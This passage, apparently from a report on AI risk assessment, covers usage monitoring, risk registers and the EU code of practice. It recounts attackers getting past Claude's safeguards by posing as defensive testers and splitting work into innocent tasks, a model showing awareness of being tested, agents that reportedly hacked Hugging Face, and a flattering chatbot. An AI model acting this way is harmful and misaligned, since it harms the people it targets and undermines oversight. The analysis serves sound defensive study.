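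The detection rate is especially hard to check. In the example, the classifier misses ten harmful conversations among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Someone who read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI published neither error rate with its October estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off those estimates might be.

### Test results and real use in 2026

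Some warning signs appear only across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, its safety updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

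OpenAI has also started testing models against simulated users who adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. In August 2026, the results disagreed with a trial on real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a safety report published with a model), reports that 90.1% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The share of replies that broke the policies therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in the online trial on real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

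This looks similar to the decision of April 2025, when a favourable trial outweighed a warning. The 2026 trial was better evidence because it looked for bad responses rather than approval. Even so, a trial can easily be too small to detect a change in something so rare. With 100,000 users in each group for a week, and 0.15% of them showing suicidal signs, each group would contain about 150 relevant people. If the old model responded badly to 2% of them and the new one to 6%, OpenAI would see three cases against nine, a difference that could be chance. (The group sizes and failure rates are invented.)

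Newer tests also cover more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark developed with help from more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the benchmark's 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies, and that the benchmark's mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. This mismatch is sensible for a test, since a sample of ordinary traffic would contain almost no emergencies, but it means a risk assessment also needs data from real use to work out how many people a given failure rate would affect.

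Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm. An earlier model did so in 86%. The same report links long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, but doesn't establish that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

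### Summarising private conversations

Nobody could read enough conversations to learn what hundreds of millions of people do with a chatbot, and most users would not want a company's staff to try. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and the task the user wants done, and leaves out personal details.
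2. Clio groups conversations whose notes are similar.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations.
4. Clio arranges the remaining groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

A risk assessor receives a description of a pattern and its size, and usually doesn't see individual conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find networks of accounts producing search engine spam, even though each request looked harmless by itself. Anthropic also found that its safety classifiers were flagging harmless conversations about role-playing games.

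Anthropic extended the idea to AI agents that operate a computer in *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025). A language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can spot activity that is harmful only in bulk, such as click farming. OpenAI publishes aggregated figures through its Signals project. According to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), these figures cover individual plans, so they do not show how businesses use ChatGPT.

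Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it also removes rare events. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, spread evenly over 20 topics. If Clio discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it would discard all 100 harmful ones. Anthropic therefore relaxes the protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts.

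### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified targeted organisations.

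Capability threat models already covered the risk that an AI model might help with hacking. The investigation added an account of how the safeguards failed. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they divided the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. A classifier that judged each request separately would have had little reason to flag them, so, as with the spam networks, someone had to look at the activity as a whole.

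The case is also relevant to SaferAI's risk models, in which late-2025 AI reduced the expected harm from state espionage, partly because its mistakes could mislead skilled attackers. Claude did sometimes invent login details or exaggerate what it had found, so the attackers had to check its work, but they evidently still thought it was worth using. One case can't show whether Claude made them more successful.

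One case also cannot show how common such campaigns are, because Anthropic can count only those it detects. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details other defenders would need to look for the same attackers or check its conclusions.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a million people use a model and no catastrophe follows. The true rate might still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, an analyst looks for the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

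(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000,000

If a company records a million uses without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is about three per million uses. A service with a billion uses a week could have 3,000 catastrophes a week at that rate, so the clean record rules out very little. The company would need about three billion uses without a catastrophe to lower the bound to one in a billion, the figure in American aviation rules.

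Even these bounds assume that the uses are independent. If the million uses came from 10,000 people who each repeated nearly the same task 100 times, they would be closer to 10,000 independent uses, and the bound would rise to about 300 per million. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the catastrophe and that future use will resemble past use. A new model breaks the last assumption because its abilities may attract people who had no reason to use the old one.

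The same formula applies when developers replay past work with a new model before releasing it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had one of its September models redo 50,319 coding tasks from internal use. OpenAI's monitor flagged 42 of them at severity level 3 or above and none at level 4. The previous model had 66 flags at level 3 or above. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound for level-4 flags is about 60 per million tasks. The replay also differed somewhat from real use, in that the new model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 4.8% of the tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

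Usage evidence is more useful for events that are common enough to count. It can help estimate how often people misuse an existing capability, which is a term in the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues use. It can also show how often users get past a safeguard, the factor SaferAI wanted to add to its models. And it can suggest new branches for a fault tree, as the GPT-4o update did. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so these new branches are valuable.

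Evidence from use after release cannot provide a frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened. Companies also need separate monitoring for harm during training or internal use, such as a coding agent sabotaging its developer's software before release, because customer conversations contain no evidence of it.

Other effects never appear in a transcript. NPR reports the case of a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Neither her family nor her therapist knew how serious her condition was. Months later, a friend found the chat log on her laptop, and it contained signs of distress they had not seen. But an analyst with only the log would not have known that she died. Lost friendships or declining skills would be even harder to detect, because they happen gradually and mostly outside the chat.

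### Privacy and control of the data

People who believe a chatbot conversation is private may say things they would tell nobody else. If they learn that a company analyses these conversations, some may stop asking for help. The records could also leak, or a court could order the company to hand them over. Monitoring could even bias the evidence it collects if people with the most sensitive problems moved to services that don't monitor them.

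Companies can reply that software does most of the reading and that analysts see groups instead of individuals. This is a good answer for studies of general patterns, but a weaker one for serious misuse, where staff need to identify the account, and for OpenAI's safety summaries, which describe a particular person. OpenAI limits the summaries' scope and how long it keeps them, but they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its tests, so some probably contain mistakes about users in crisis.

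Another problem is that the companies under assessment hold the data. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the public's ignorance on the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies. A company can choose which figures to publish and when, and can change its definitions between estimates. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to monitor models after release, but monitoring alone does not give researchers access to the results.

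Companies have shared some data with outsiders. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in mental-health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users seek support, which it used to make the simulations more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes still respond poorly to creative writing and role-play about suicide. The test is useful independent evidence of how models respond, but simulations can't confirm what share of real users are in crisis.

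A dispute over ChatGPT's version for teenagers shows how little outsiders can settle without the company's records. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to take effect and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked to a parent's account for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. An auditor with confidential access to OpenAI's records could take a random sample of real linked accounts and measure the time from the first serious warning sign to the alert.

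## Putting catastrophic and diffuse harms in one risk register

A company that can estimate how many of its users are in distress each week still has to weigh that distress against catastrophes that have never happened. Organisations usually do this with a risk register, which lists each risk with its estimated likelihood and impact and a named owner. For AI, they have to decide whether to list sudden catastrophes alongside diffuse harms, which have no single triggering event and either affect many people slightly or build up over a long time. The British government mostly keeps the two apart, while China's main framework for AI safety puts them together.

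### Three British lists

The UK's National Risk Register covers emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the current edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then score it on two scales and plot it on a matrix:

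| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood is the chance of the event happening in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

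The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It has done so since the 2023 register, although Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes that edition as describing AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute". The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) now covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document. Its entry on AI concentrates on frontier models and includes bias, loss of privacy, disinformation, fraud, job losses and energy use. It also links AI to cyberattacks and bioweapon design, but doesn't mention loss of control.

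The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that leaving chronic risks out made the register more usable for people who prepare for emergencies. *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the register as covering discrete events that require an emergency response and are likely within two to five years. The Chronic Risks Analysis gives as a further reason that probabilistic assessment is less effective for systemic, enduring risks. It instead uses published research, workshops on possible futures and a map of how the risks affect one another, and it gives no scores for likelihood or impact.

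In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, replying in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to a third list, a separate AI risk register that already includes them. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this register to 2023 and a government team of policymakers and AI experts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the register, says it gives a likelihood and an impact for each risk, and has committed to publishing it. Britain therefore has a combined register for AI risks, but it is separate from the one emergency planners use.

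The chronic label fits job losses better than it fits an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack would be a discrete event within the register's time window. The government can reply that it plans for consequences that many risks share, so a plan for a blackout works whether or not the attackers used AI. This is a good answer for blackouts but a weaker one for loss of control, because a blackout plan doesn't cover who can order a company to shut down a model or how anyone would confirm that no copy is still running.

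### China's framework and the MIT repository

China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted the framework with research organisations, professional institutions and leading companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three categories: inherent risks, which come from the technology itself; application risks, which come from its use; and derivative risks, which are its wider effects. Its examples include false statements by chatbots, the spread of deepfakes, knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons, carbon emissions and AI self-awareness.

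The framework contains a short threat model for weapons. China Daily quotes its warning that training data may include basic knowledge about such weapons, that some systems can also look up more, and that terrorists could use both. The framework's term for this is "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, which is different from people losing control of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern about losing control of AI systems too, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing attention to online content.

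The three categories sort risks by source, not size. The framework's approach to grading seems less settled. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) says the framework explores ways to grade risks, and Geopolitechs lists classification and grading by sector among its governance measures. Grading by sector would suit a medical chatbot better than weapons knowledge, which a general-purpose model could give to a user in any sector. Still, a developer who works through the whole framework has to consider both weapons and carbon emissions, while a British emergency planner using only the National Risk Register does not.

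The MIT AI Risk Repository is a research counterpart, and belongs to what Ziosi and colleagues call a growing number of taxonomies of AI risks and harms. Peter Slattery and colleagues launched it in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, and it now has more than 1,600. They sort the risks into seven domains, from discrimination to failures of AI systems. They also record whether a person or an AI causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

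The repository lists risks but does not include the likelihoods, impacts and owners that a risk register needs. Counting entries cannot fill this gap, because a risk that appears in forty frameworks may be widely discussed among researchers without being large. To rank the entries, someone has to judge how likely and how severe each one is, across very different kinds of harm. One way to do this is the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies.

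### Equal expected harm in opposite corners

Suppose an AI system creates two risks. One is a catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a million units of harm. The other is a diffuse harm that costs 1,000 units every year without fail. (The numbers here and below are invented.) Their expected harm is equal:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 units a year

The catastrophe has about a 0.5% chance over five years, which scores 2 on the British likelihood scale, while the diffuse harm is certain and scores 5. If a million units scores 5 for impact and each step down is a tenfold reduction, the 5,000 units of diffuse harm over five years score 2. The two risks are therefore close to opposite corners of the matrix.

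The catastrophe's position also depends on who causes it. If terrorists used AI to cause it, officials would assess its likelihood over only two years. The chance over that period is 0.1999%, just under the cut-off, so the likelihood score falls to 1 even though the yearly chance hasn't changed. It is unclear which period would apply to a misaligned model, which might act against people's wishes without anyone having planned an attack.

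The two risks also need different responses. For the catastrophe, a government needs prevention, an emergency plan and someone with the authority to act quickly. For the diffuse harm, a developer can change the product, measure the harm again a few months later and perhaps compensate people. Suppose a safeguard would halve either risk. The expected benefit is 500 units a year in both cases, but only the reduction in diffuse harm would show up in the records, because even without a safeguard there is a 98% chance that twenty years would pass without the catastrophe.

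### Time, reversibility and people

A five-year window can miss growth in a harm. If the diffuse harm rises by 10% a year, it totals about 6,100 units over five years instead of 5,000, and its score stays the same. Over twenty years, the total is about 57,000 units instead of 20,000.

Expected harm also depends on whether society recovers. Suppose the million units consist of 100,000 a year for ten years, after which society recovers. If it never recovers, harm at the same yearly rate adds up to ten million units over a century. Both cases score 5 for impact, because the scale has nothing above "catastrophic". Diffuse harm can be irreversible too, for instance if a profession stops training people and its skills disappear.

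The total doesn't show how harm is distributed. A thousand units of harm may be a nuisance when spread over a million people but could ruin the lives of a few hundred if concentrated on them. The Chronic Risks Analysis warns that biased AI could be particularly harmful to vulnerable groups, which a national average would obscure.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is over how to compare harms with no common unit, such as deaths and a loss of trust in elections. The British method avoids adding them up by basing the score on the worst of the seven dimensions. But officials still had to decide how large an economic loss should get the same score as a given number of deaths, which in effect sets an exchange rate between the two. The method could also give moderate damage on all seven dimensions the same score as moderate damage on one.

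An assessor could instead keep the seven scores separate and call one risk worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. This avoids weighing one dimension against another, but it leaves many pairs of risks unranked. If a cyberattack would do more economic damage and a biased welfare system would do more damage to rights, the rule doesn't rank them, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose which to address first. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and which stakeholders it involves. That is a reason to involve the people who would bear the harm before anyone assigns scores.

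### Small harms that make a shock worse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the two risks, treated as independent so far, may be connected. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, from accumulative existential risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. She thinks this view can reconcile people who study AI's present harms with people who worry about extinction.

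The invented example shows why the link matters to a register. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening each year, and strong institutions contain all but 1 in 100 such attacks. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1% a year, as before. Now suppose the diffuse harm weakens those institutions, so that 5 in 100 attacks get out of hand:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Expected harm from the catastrophe rises from 1,000 to 5,000 units a year. The diffuse harm therefore adds 4,000 units indirectly, four times what it causes directly. If the two risks are on separate lists, the diffuse harm still appears as 1,000 units. The planners responsible for the catastrophe might then spend their whole budget on blocking attacks and nothing on the institutions that contain them.

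The objection is that nobody can demonstrate such a chain. Scandals, rising prices and wars also reduce trust in government, and institutions sometimes become stronger after a small shock. The story is also so flexible that almost any harm could become an existential risk with enough steps. If the share of attacks that get out of hand under weakened institutions is 1.1 in 100 rather than 5 in 100, the indirect harm is only 100 units, and no one has measured the real share.

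There is some support for the general pattern. The Chronic Risks Analysis asserts that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, citing climate change and severe weather. In its foreword, the minister Pat McFadden writes that underinvestment in public services and inequality worsened the impact of Covid-19. That conclusion was politically convenient, since his party was in opposition when the pandemic began, and Britain did not collapse. The evidence makes it plausible that slow damage worsens shocks, but the claim that slow damage from AI could end in existential catastrophe goes much further.

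Nobody has observed a decisive or an accumulative AI catastrophe, so a register that excludes accumulative risk for lack of proof should exclude decisive risk too. It is better to test individual links in the causal chain. For example, a government could check whether hospitals that replaced experienced staff with AI take longer to restore services after cyberattacks. A clear negative result would be a reason to remove that link from the register.

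### Arguments over a single list

A shared list makes links between risks easier to record. The map in the Chronic Risks Analysis connects AI to organised crime, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons. It also shows that the dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it. The Chronic Risks Analysis concludes that reducing other risks would do little about this dominance, so it needs its own measures. Separate lists would not provide these counts, although the counts don't show how strong each link is. A single list can also make omissions easier to notice. Loss of control is missing from the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and when there are separate lists, the people writing each one can assume that the subject belongs on another. Companies that divide the work between separate review teams could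 miss risks in the same way.

Opponents of a single list worry that sorting it could hide extreme risks. Frequent harms produce complaints, lawsuits and new figures every month, while the entry for an extreme risk may not change for years. A manager who reviews only the ten risks with the most incidents would never see it. A short list, such as the list of systemic risks in the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, reduces this danger.

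The opposite worry is that speculative numbers will draw attention away from harm that people are already suffering. The House of Lords Library says it is uncertain how likely loss of control may be, or how large its impact. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of the million-unit catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Its expected harm is then between 10 and 10,000 units a year, which ranges from a hundredth of the diffuse harm to ten times as much, depending on which expert the assessor asks.

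Estimates can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. In September 2026, NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* attributed the forecast in its headline to the Alan Turing Institute. The passage it quotes describes a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge in five years. It treats loss of human control as a further step, which could follow if institutions can't evaluate what the systems propose or respond quickly enough. An assessor who based a likelihood score on the headline would miss that step.

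Both worries are about ranking every risk by one number. They are much weaker objections to a register that keeps the risks and their links together without putting them all in a single ranking.

### One register with separate acceptance rules

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set in advance. A register could apply the same idea by giving each kind of harm its own rule:

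| | Catastrophe | Diffuse harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rule | A chance below 1 in 100,000 a year, whatever the benefits | Below 500 units a year and not rising, with no group bearing more than twice its share |
| Main evidence | Capability tests, tests of safeguards, study of who can intervene | Usage data, surveys, complaints |
| Links | Conditions that would make the event more likely or harder to contain | Emergencies that the harm could worsen |

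Each risk in the example breaks the rule set for it, so the developer has to act on both. The rules set a minimum for each risk but don't settle how to divide a limited budget between them.

British practice already includes parts of this design. Whenever the government updates the National Risk Register, the officials responsible for each emergency must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. The UK Health Security Agency's first assessment of health risks similarly treats antimicrobial resistance as a driver of several other risks over the next five years. Treating AI as a driver works well for misuse, because cyberattacks and biological attacks already have entries whose scores officials can raise, but loss of control would still need its own entry.

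The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the government should assess vulnerability for acute risks as well as chronic ones, including how well existing safeguards work and how quickly a risk develops. In the cyberattack example, this would mean estimating how many attacks in 100 escalate beyond control, which is the number the diffuse harm affects.

Catastrophic risks can also stay on the shared list and have their own decision-makers. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government reported strengthening oversight of each catastrophic risk, with a way to escalate problems to a committee of the National Security Council. It agreed that pandemics and national power outages need more direction from the centre of government.

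Separate rules give companies an incentive to classify a risk under the more lenient one. A company might describe its agents' growing permissions as a diffuse problem of workplace efficiency and so avoid the strict limit on catastrophes. Accumulative risks belong in both categories, so they should have to satisfy both rules.

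## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to do this, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show this another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter combines capability threat models and system-level safety analysis in a single process.

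The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. "Systemic" therefore refers to the scale of the harm, not to system-level analysis. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

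### What signatories have to do

The chapter does not label its steps by tradition, but they divide roughly as follows:

| Step | What the developer does | Main origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Includes four named risks and searches for others | Both |
| Scenarios and risk modelling | Traces pathways from the model to the harm | Capability threat models |
| Model evaluation | Tests what the model can do and tends to do | Capability threat models |
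| Acceptance | Compares the model with tiers of capability | Capability threat models |
| Safeguards | Protects the model and restricts its use | Both |
| Monitoring after release | Collects evidence from users and affected groups | System safety |
| Incident reports | Reconstructs the chain of events | System safety |
| Responsibilities and culture | Assigns roles and protects people who speak up | System safety |

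The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples include harm to public mental health, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. In this search, developers consider the model's abilities and tendencies, and circumstances such as how closely people oversee it, how many use it and how vulnerable its surroundings are. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than companies' existing practice.

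For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, as in SaferAI's cybercrime models, or a word such as "moderate". The developer also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from incident databases or interviews with vulnerable groups. Tests have to give the model the tools it will have in use and draw out at least as much of its ability as a relevant attacker could. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

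Capability matters most at the acceptance stage. For each named risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Other measures, such as risk estimates, are optional. For the coding agent with write access, a tier might be "can hide a backdoor from a skilled reviewer". The tiers don't have to specify how many changes each reviewer handles or how quickly someone can stop the agent. The developer must still consider everything it has learned and leave a safety margin for safeguards that fail. A finding that reviewers are overworked could therefore change the decision, but someone would have to judge how much it matters, whereas the capability result has a measurable limit.

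If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and gradual release, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. On security, the developer must defend against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million, and against insiders, defined to include AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

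After release, the developer monitors use and gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must submit a first report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The final report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which centres on the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and the safeguards that failed. In a case like Uber's, a developer could complete this analysis without examining whether managers had been checking on their staff.

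The rules on responsibility fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published procedures. A signatory must assign people to manage each risk, monitor that work, check it independently and oversee it at board level. The executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development, unless the company is small. The signatory must also promote a healthy risk culture in which, for example, staff feel able to raise concerns and managers act on them. But the chapter doesn't specifically require a signatory to name the person who can cut off a model in an emergency, which was one of the most important gaps.

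### Harmful manipulation from start to finish

The chapter defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that holds convincing personal conversations. (The scenario and its numbers are invented.)

1. The developer includes manipulation in its assessment because it is a named risk.
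2. It writes a scenario in which a political consultancy uses the model to run fake accounts before a close referendum. Voters think they are chatting with neighbours.
3. It studies past influence campaigns and interviews election officials about how quickly social networks remove fake accounts.
4. It runs a trial in which 5% of people change their vote after talking to the model, compared with 3% after talking to a human campaigner.
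5. It estimates the harm. If the accounts contact two million voters and 10% of them have a full conversation, the model changes 10,000 votes.
6. It compares the model with its tiers. The model is more persuasive than an average campaigner, which is the first tier, but less persuasive than the best ones, which is the second.
7. It trains the model to refuse to pose as a voter, limits accounts that hold thousands of political conversations, and repeats the assessment.
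8. After release, it searches its usage data for groups of accounts with similar political conversations and stays in contact with election officials.
9. If a campaign gets through and violates fundamental rights, the developer sends a first report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.
10. Throughout, a product executive manages the risk, another executive with no product role monitors that work, internal auditors check it and a board committee oversees it.

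The capability test accounts for less of the danger than it might seem. If the model were only as persuasive as a human campaigner, it would still change 6,000 votes:

2,000,000 × 10% × 3% = 6,000

A consultancy whose human staff could hold only 20,000 conversations would change 600 votes. Most of the increase therefore comes from the number of conversations, which a persuasion score doesn't measure. If a developer defined its tiers only by persuasiveness, a model that changes 6,000 votes would fall below the first tier. The chapter allows the developer to avoid this by including the estimated number of votes changed in its tier definitions. If the social networks removed half the accounts before any conversation took place, the harm would halve without any change to the model.

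### The search for other risks

A developer must analyse any other systemic risk it identifies much as it would a named one. The main difference is that, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer can use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for risks such as discrimination, which don't necessarily increase with a model's abilities.

Many diffuse harms may never reach the analysis stage, because a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. For example, a chatbot might flatter people in distress, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. A weaker model can flatter people too, so a developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and not analyse it further. A regulator could reply that a more capable model sustains longer and more personal conversations, and that public mental health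 is one of the chapter's own examples. The experts who led the drafting seem to favour a narrow reading, since they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

The extra work involved also discourages developers from searching thoroughly for further risks. Each additional risk they find requires its own scenarios and tests, usually with outside evaluators, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

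Published company policies suggest that companies focus mostly on a few severe risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that nearly all of the policies public by April 2026 set triggers for weapons and cyberattacks, which are only two of the four named risks. This is indirect evidence, because companies also test for harms that have no trigger, as OpenAI does for emotional reliance. OpenAI's tests followed complaints and usage data, so they don't show that the code's open search works.

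The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is in a better position to judge, because each developer's report to it must describe how the developer searched for other risks. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could publish how many other risks developers identified and how many they tested, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

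### Signatures and enforcement

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Not all signatories follow the Safety and Security chapter's process, because several are small developers whose models probably don't pose systemic risk. METR (2025), a research non-profit, has published an example of the framework that signatories must write, based on a hypothetical developer.

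The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

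The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, adds that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include reducing risk and reporting serious incidents.

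The AI Office also introduced a whistleblower tool, which the experts behind the chapter had recommended in 2025. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies to receive requests, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Most of the reported questions concern how a company contains, checks and monitors its models, so early enforcement has concentrated on the system around the model. None concerns the search for other risks. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had not yet found a violation or imposed a penalty.

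Incident reporting has already exposed a disagreement over what counts as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office when its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

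If nothing serious happened, the RubyGems case might be a near miss, which the chapter defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. After a near miss, a developer may have to review its framework or update its report on a model, but it doesn't have to file a separate incident report. This is a weakness from a system-safety perspective, because near misses can reveal a failing control before anyone gets hurt.

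### Models that never reach the market

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 also raised doubts about which models the law covers. OpenAI attributed the hack mainly to an internal research model it had never placed on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Article 55 duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market.

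Under the chapter, a signatory's framework must take account of the models it is developing or using, and "use" includes the signatory's own use. The signatory promises to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Its security duties also cover unreleased models and include sandboxes to stop them from copying themselves out.

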